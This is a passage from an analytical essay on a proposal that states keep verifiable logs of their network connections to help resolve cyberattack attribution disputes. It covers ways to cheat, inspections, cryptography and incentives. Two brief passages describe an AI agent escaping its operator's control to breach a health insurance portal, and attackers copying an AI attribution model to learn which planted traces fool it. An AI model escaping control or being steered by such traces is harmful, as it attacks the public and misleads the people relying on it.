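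Deciding to release the data will probably take longer than transferring it. A's intelligence service will want to check what else the records would reveal, and ministers may have to approve the disclosure. Reinhold and Reuter mention in a footnote that A could give B direct access to its databases in an extreme case, where B has to avert a danger immediately. They concede that this would have greater political drawbacks. B could search at once, but A could not filter the records first. A would also have to set up a separate copy for B to search, since no military would let a rival log in to its working network.

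If the attack is still under way, current records may be more useful than old ones. A could show B its gateway traffic as it happens. If D's machine kept receiving commands while A's gateways had no contact with it, B would have some reason to look for the attacker outside A.

Automated defences could leave even less time. In *Artificial Intelligence and Cyber Weapons*, a chapter first published in 2022, Reinhold and Reuter (2024) expect armed forces to use AI to analyse attacks because the amount of data is growing while the time to react is shrinking. They warn that such a system may misidentify an attack's origin because its training was inadequate, its data was biased, or the attacker planted false traces. An attacker who obtained the model and its training data could build a copy and test which traces would lead it to attribute the attack to A.

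Human operators may miss the mistake because they have no time to check the result or nothing better to rely on. B might then be unable to explain to A why its systems reacted as they did, which would make it harder to calm the situation.

B would have to limit the software's automatic reactions to B's own systems until A has had a chance to answer. The software could still block the connections from D's machine, which would stop that part of the attack and do little harm to A. But if it struck back at A's networks without human approval, even a perfect log would come too late to prevent the retaliation.

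## Why an accuser might still doubt the logs

The proposal assumes that A has kept complete and honest logs. B has little reason to believe this, because A's own staff recorded and stored the logs and chose which ones to present. Reinhold and Reuter concede that a state in control of its logs can always cheat, and they answer some of the resulting objections better than others.

### Connections and gateways missing from the log

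Sealing protects only records that exist, so the easiest way for a state to cheat is never to record the incriminating connection. It could set a gateway to ignore that connection or leave a whole gateway unlogged.

Reinhold and Reuter answer that B has records too. If B's gateways recorded a connection from A's network and A's log doesn't contain it, a simple comparison will reveal the omission.

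This works if A attacked B directly. If A went through D's machine, B's records show only the traffic from D. A has left its connection to D out of the log, though D's hosting company or an internet provider along the route may have a record of it. If D refuses to help or has deleted its records, B has nothing to compare with A's log. The check therefore misses the indirect attacks that make the scheme necessary, since direct attacks are the ones B could most easily have traced by itself.

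B could learn a little more by also comparing records of harmless traffic. Officials in A presumably visit B's government websites sometimes, and both sets of records should show those visits. If A's log is missing the visits from a whole block of A's addresses, A has probably left out a gateway. But A would pass this test if it had removed only one evening's connections to D's hosting company.

Reinhold and Reuter also suggest running the logging program in a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor meant to protect a program even from the computer's owner. B could then check that A's gateway was running the agreed program with the agreed rules. But the program could still log only the traffic that A sends through it. In 2025, researchers also showed that an owner with physical access can defeat this protection in current processors, which Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025)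 acknowledges. Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) points out that the hardware should resist this very threat.

There is also a political problem. *EXTRUST*, a 2023 paper by Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues on a different system, calls trusted hardware unsuitable for use between states because they would have to trust the countries that make the processors not to build in backdoors. That objection applies equally to the logs. Trusted hardware would make cheating harder and more expensive, but a hostile government would still have reasons to doubt the result.

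### Attacks through proxies

A state can also have a proxy carry out the attack. Reinhold and Reuter give the example of Russia's "patriotic hackers", officially civilian groups suspected of taking direction from Russian intelligence services. The two researchers see no technical solution to this, since a proxy works outside the logged networks and they reject any wider logging.

They hope instead that the state's involvement will be discovered. Its officers may control the proxy's computers from a logged network and leave traces in the logs. Journalists and civil society groups may expose the arrangement, or foreign intelligence services may uncover it. A later investigation may also contradict the clean log.

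The first of these hopes depends on officers being careless, since they could instead give a proxy its orders in person or by phone. A message sent through an ordinary encrypted service would appear in the log only as a connection to that service. Tor, a network that hides the origin of a connection by passing it through several servers, creates a similar problem. Reinhold and Reuter note that A could still show that its networks had no contact with Tor's servers during the attack. That would help A if it never uses Tor, but an intelligence service may well use it every day for harmless research.

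The proposal also leaves unclear who counts as a proxy. In one place, Reinhold and Reuter want logs from institutions under direct state control that are likely to operate in foreign networks, such as the military and intelligence services. In another, they limit the logs to networks run by the military and intelligence services. The Russian research institute that the US blamed for the Saudi attack would probably have to keep logs under the first description but not the second. If the accusation is right and the institute used its own network, Russia could have disclosed complete and genuine military logs that contained no trace of the attack. A treaty could list the institutions by name, but it would probably miss some until an incident exposed them.

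Some attackers have no state behind them, and Reinhold and Reuter acknowledge that their scheme cannot stop them. Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, escapes the control of the private company running it and breaks into a data portal of B's public health insurance. If B suspects A and asks for its military logs, they will accurately show no attack, which should count in A's favour. But they won't help B identify the company, whose networks are exempt from logging. B would also find it hard to tell these logs from those of a guilty A that had attacked through a proxy.

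### How far a clean log should change B's mind

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on these unlogged routes. In it, B is 70% sure that A is guilty before seeing the log. If A is innocent, the probability of a clean log is 0.95, which allows for an occasional chance contact with D's hosting company. If A is guilty, the probability is also 0.95 if it used an unlogged route (an omitted connection, an unlogged gateway or a proxy), but 0.05 if it used a logged one.

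Let u be the probability that a guilty A would use an unlogged route. Then

```
P(clean | guilty) = 0.95 × u + 0.05 × (1 − u)

P(guilty | clean) =            0.7 × P(clean | guilty)
                    ------------------------------------------
                    0.7 × P(clean | guilty)  +  0.3 × 0.95
```

The second line is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence. For u = 0.8, the first line gives 0.77 and the second gives 0.539/0.824, or about 65%.

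| Chance that a guilty A uses an unlogged route | P(clean \| guilty) | B's belief in A's guilt after a clean log |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.05 | 11% |
| 10% | 0.14 | 26% |
| 40% | 0.41 | 50% |
| 80% | 0.77 | 65% |
| 100% | 0.95 | 70% |

With these numbers, a clean log makes A more likely innocent than guilty only if B thinks a guilty A would have had less than about a 40% chance of avoiding the logged gateways. For a planned attack, 80% seems more realistic than 10%, because an intelligence service knows which of its gateways keep logs and has months to prepare.

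A log that isn't clean has a larger effect than a clean one. At 80%, it would raise B's belief from 70% to 91%, so an innocent A risks a rise of 21 percentage points from an unlucky contact in the hope of a fall of five. Such a contact would occur only one time in twenty by chance, but the real attacker, C, could make it more likely by having D's machine open a connection to the public website of A's defence ministry during the attack. A's gateway would log this correctly, and the record would look like a hijacked machine contacting its controller.

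*How to De-Escalate a Cyber Conflict* (2022) warns of "spoilers", third parties who want a conflict to continue and can exploit the difficulty of attribution. It also warns against biased readings of ambiguous evidence. An accuser that is already 70% sure the other state was behind the attack is likely to read the logs in the way least favourable to that state.

### Inspections

Neutral inspectors could make unlogged routes less likely. Reinhold and Reuter suggest having them examine the gateways, on site or while the gateways are running. Their models for this are the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitored Iran's nuclear programme, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

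*Verification in Cyberspace* (Reinhold and Reuter, 2024) describes how IAEA inspectors enter nuclear facilities, count equipment, take samples, measure radiation, seal devices and install cameras. OPCW inspectors check chemical plants and laboratories and take samples there. Both can compare their findings with a declared number, a limit or a list of prohibited items. Software is much harder to inspect because people can copy it without effort, hide it in encrypted storage, and use the same program either to test their own network or to attack someone else's.

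Gateways are more promising to inspect, since they are physical machines with cables. *Verification in Cyberspace* lists the number of connections to outside networks and the amount of data passing through them as things an outsider can measure. Inspectors could presumably count the lines leaving a military headquarters and check that each passes through a logged gateway. They could also compare the amount of data flowing through a line with the total in the log.

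These checks might expose an unlogged gateway, but they would be unlikely to reveal that a single connection was missing from the logs. The hypothetical attack on B's power company involved 24.6 megabytes, while a one-gigabit-per-second line can carry almost 11 terabytes a day. The inspectors also wouldn't find an officer working from a rented flat. In *Verification in Cyberspace*, published a year after the article on the logs, Reinhold and Reuter still leave to future research the problem of how to stop states from circumventing or manipulating the monitoring.

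### Disclosure without exposing other operations

Inspectors would have to enter buildings that intelligence services keep closed even to most of their own government. Disclosing a log is less intrusive, but it may still reveal A's operations in other countries. Reinhold and Reuter propose shortening the addresses in the log to reduce this risk. They also reply that A keeps the log to itself and discloses it only to avert an imminent crisis. Disclosing the log rarely means that A takes the risk less often, but it doesn't make each disclosure safer. The risk also makes a refusal hard to interpret, because a guilty A would refuse, but an innocent A with a valuable source in a fifth country might refuse too.

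Reinhold worked on a similar problem in ExTRUST, a system that lets states compare their secret stockpiles of exploits. An exploit is a method of using a security flaw to get into a computer. If two states have the same exploit, it is worth less to both, and they might agree to report the flaw so the manufacturer can fix it. But neither wants to show the other its list.

Reinhold and colleagues first built a prototype in which each state describes its flaws in a standard form and stores only the hashes of these descriptions in a shared record. Equal hashes mean that the descriptions match. However, any participant can guess likely descriptions, hash them and search its own copy of the record without anyone noticing. Hashed internet addresses would be even easier to guess, because the older addressing standard allows only about 4.3 billion addresses.

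A second version therefore uses multi-party computation, in which the states' computers jointly calculate a result without revealing their inputs to each other. For every flaw, a state enters two random keys. The calculation returns one key if at least one other state has the same flaw, and the other key if none does. All participants see the returned keys, but only the state that entered them knows which flaw they belong to. The design should protect a state's list of flaws even if all the other participants cheat.

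Five states with up to 500 flaws each would need an estimated time of about 31 minutes, and 15 states with up to 1,000 each would need more than eight hours. These estimates come from timing a random calculation of similar size, not the finished system.

Reinhold has not proposed this method for the logs, so this is an inference. A would enter the networks it contacted during the attack, B would enter the servers it suspects, and both would learn only whether there was a match, so A would not have to expose its other operations or B the servers it had discovered. However, log files are much longer than lists of exploits. If the estimated time for two states grew in proportion to the number of entries, the 41,208 records in the invented example would take almost five hours. A could shorten this by entering each network only once, and faster methods exist for comparing just two lists.

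But the calculation protects A's input without checking that it is true, so A could leave out the incriminating network here as well. B could also misuse the method by entering servers unrelated to the attack to find out where else A is active, so the two sides would have to limit how many servers B can ask about. If there was a match, they would still need the times and volumes to judge whether it meant anything.

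*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a system in which states commit in advance to data about their warheads. The other side can later challenge these commitments and check selected information without seeing the whole inventory. A could similarly commit to its log and let B challenge individual entries. But inspectors can in principle compare an entry about a warhead with the warhead itself, while B could check an entry about a connection A made last June only against other people's records, if they still exist.

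### Why a state would keep honest logs

Since neither hardware nor cryptography can rule out cheating, Reinhold and Reuter rely on a state's self-interest to discourage it. A state wants others to believe it when it is innocent. If it uses a false log once and investigators later identify it as the attacker, nobody will trust its logs again. Reinhold and Reuter admit that cheating may help a state in the short term, but they expect it to make the scheme useless to that state in the long term.

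This is plausible for a state that expects many small accusations over the years, but less so for one planning a single major attack, which may value a few days of confusion more than its future credibility. The punishment is also slow and uncertain. The US government took three years to publicly name a culprit in the Saudi case, and an accused state can dispute the later findings as it disputed the first accusation.

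A state that keeps no logs can simply deny an attack, while a member of the scheme has to disclose its records or explain why it won't. The states with the most covert operations therefore have the least reason to join, and they are often the first suspects.

Reinhold had studied a similar conflict of interest with the political scientist Matthias Schulze. Their paper, a chapter of Reinhold's dissertation, treats hoarding security flaws as a prisoner's dilemma, where everyone would be better off cooperating but each has a reason not to. They found that uncertainty and a lack of communication push states towards the worst outcome. They recommend repeated exchanges, in which a state that cheats loses the benefits of later rounds, such as early warnings. A group of states that keep logs could work the same way, but rivals like A and B, who hardly speak to each other, would be the least likely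 to form one.

Arms control experts doubt that states would accept such limits. For *Challenges for Cyber Arms Control*, Reinhold, Pleil and Reuter (2023) interviewed ten experts from Germany, the US and Switzerland in December 2021 and January 2022. The obstacles the experts mentioned most often, by a wide margin, were states' lack of interest in an agreement and the lack of a definition of a cyberweapon. They also mentioned the difficulty of verification and the many tools that serve both attack and defence. One said that "governments are not going to give up the advantage" that these tools offer.

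The logs avoid some of these obstacles because they record connections, so nobody has to define a cyberweapon or count copies of a program. That fits the study's conclusion that states should regulate certain actions instead of the technology. But the experts saw little chance of verification because it would have to be so intrusive, and that objection applies to the logs and even more to inspections. One expert recalled that the negotiators of the chemical weapons treaty had developed "managed access", which lets the inspected state shield secrets unrelated to the treaty, to make inspections of suspected sites possible.

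The study is weak evidence about Reinhold's scheme in particular, because the published questions do not mention connection logs. Most of the experts were political scientists, all came from the Global North, and no second researcher checked how the answers were sorted. The interviews also took place before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which is unlikely to have made states more willing to open their military networks.

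A state could start logging without waiting for a treaty. Reinhold and Reuter think that even this would be a valuable signal of restraint, since the state would be recording its own operations. But other governments can't see whether it really does so, and announcing it is very easy. The signal would be stronger if the state also deposited fingerprints of its log abroad or invited inspectors. Even if nobody else trusted the log, the government could use it to check whether one of its own services had been involved in an attack before denying it.

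### Reception of the proposal

There seems to be no published critique of the proposal, no independent study that develops it and no pilot. The journal accepted the article after peer review in March 2023, 14 months after receiving it. The main follow-up is by Reinhold and Reuter themselves, who list logging connection metadata among the possible measures in *Verification in Cyberspace*. Reinhold writes in his dissertation abstract that such approaches are still new and have not yet been debated much.
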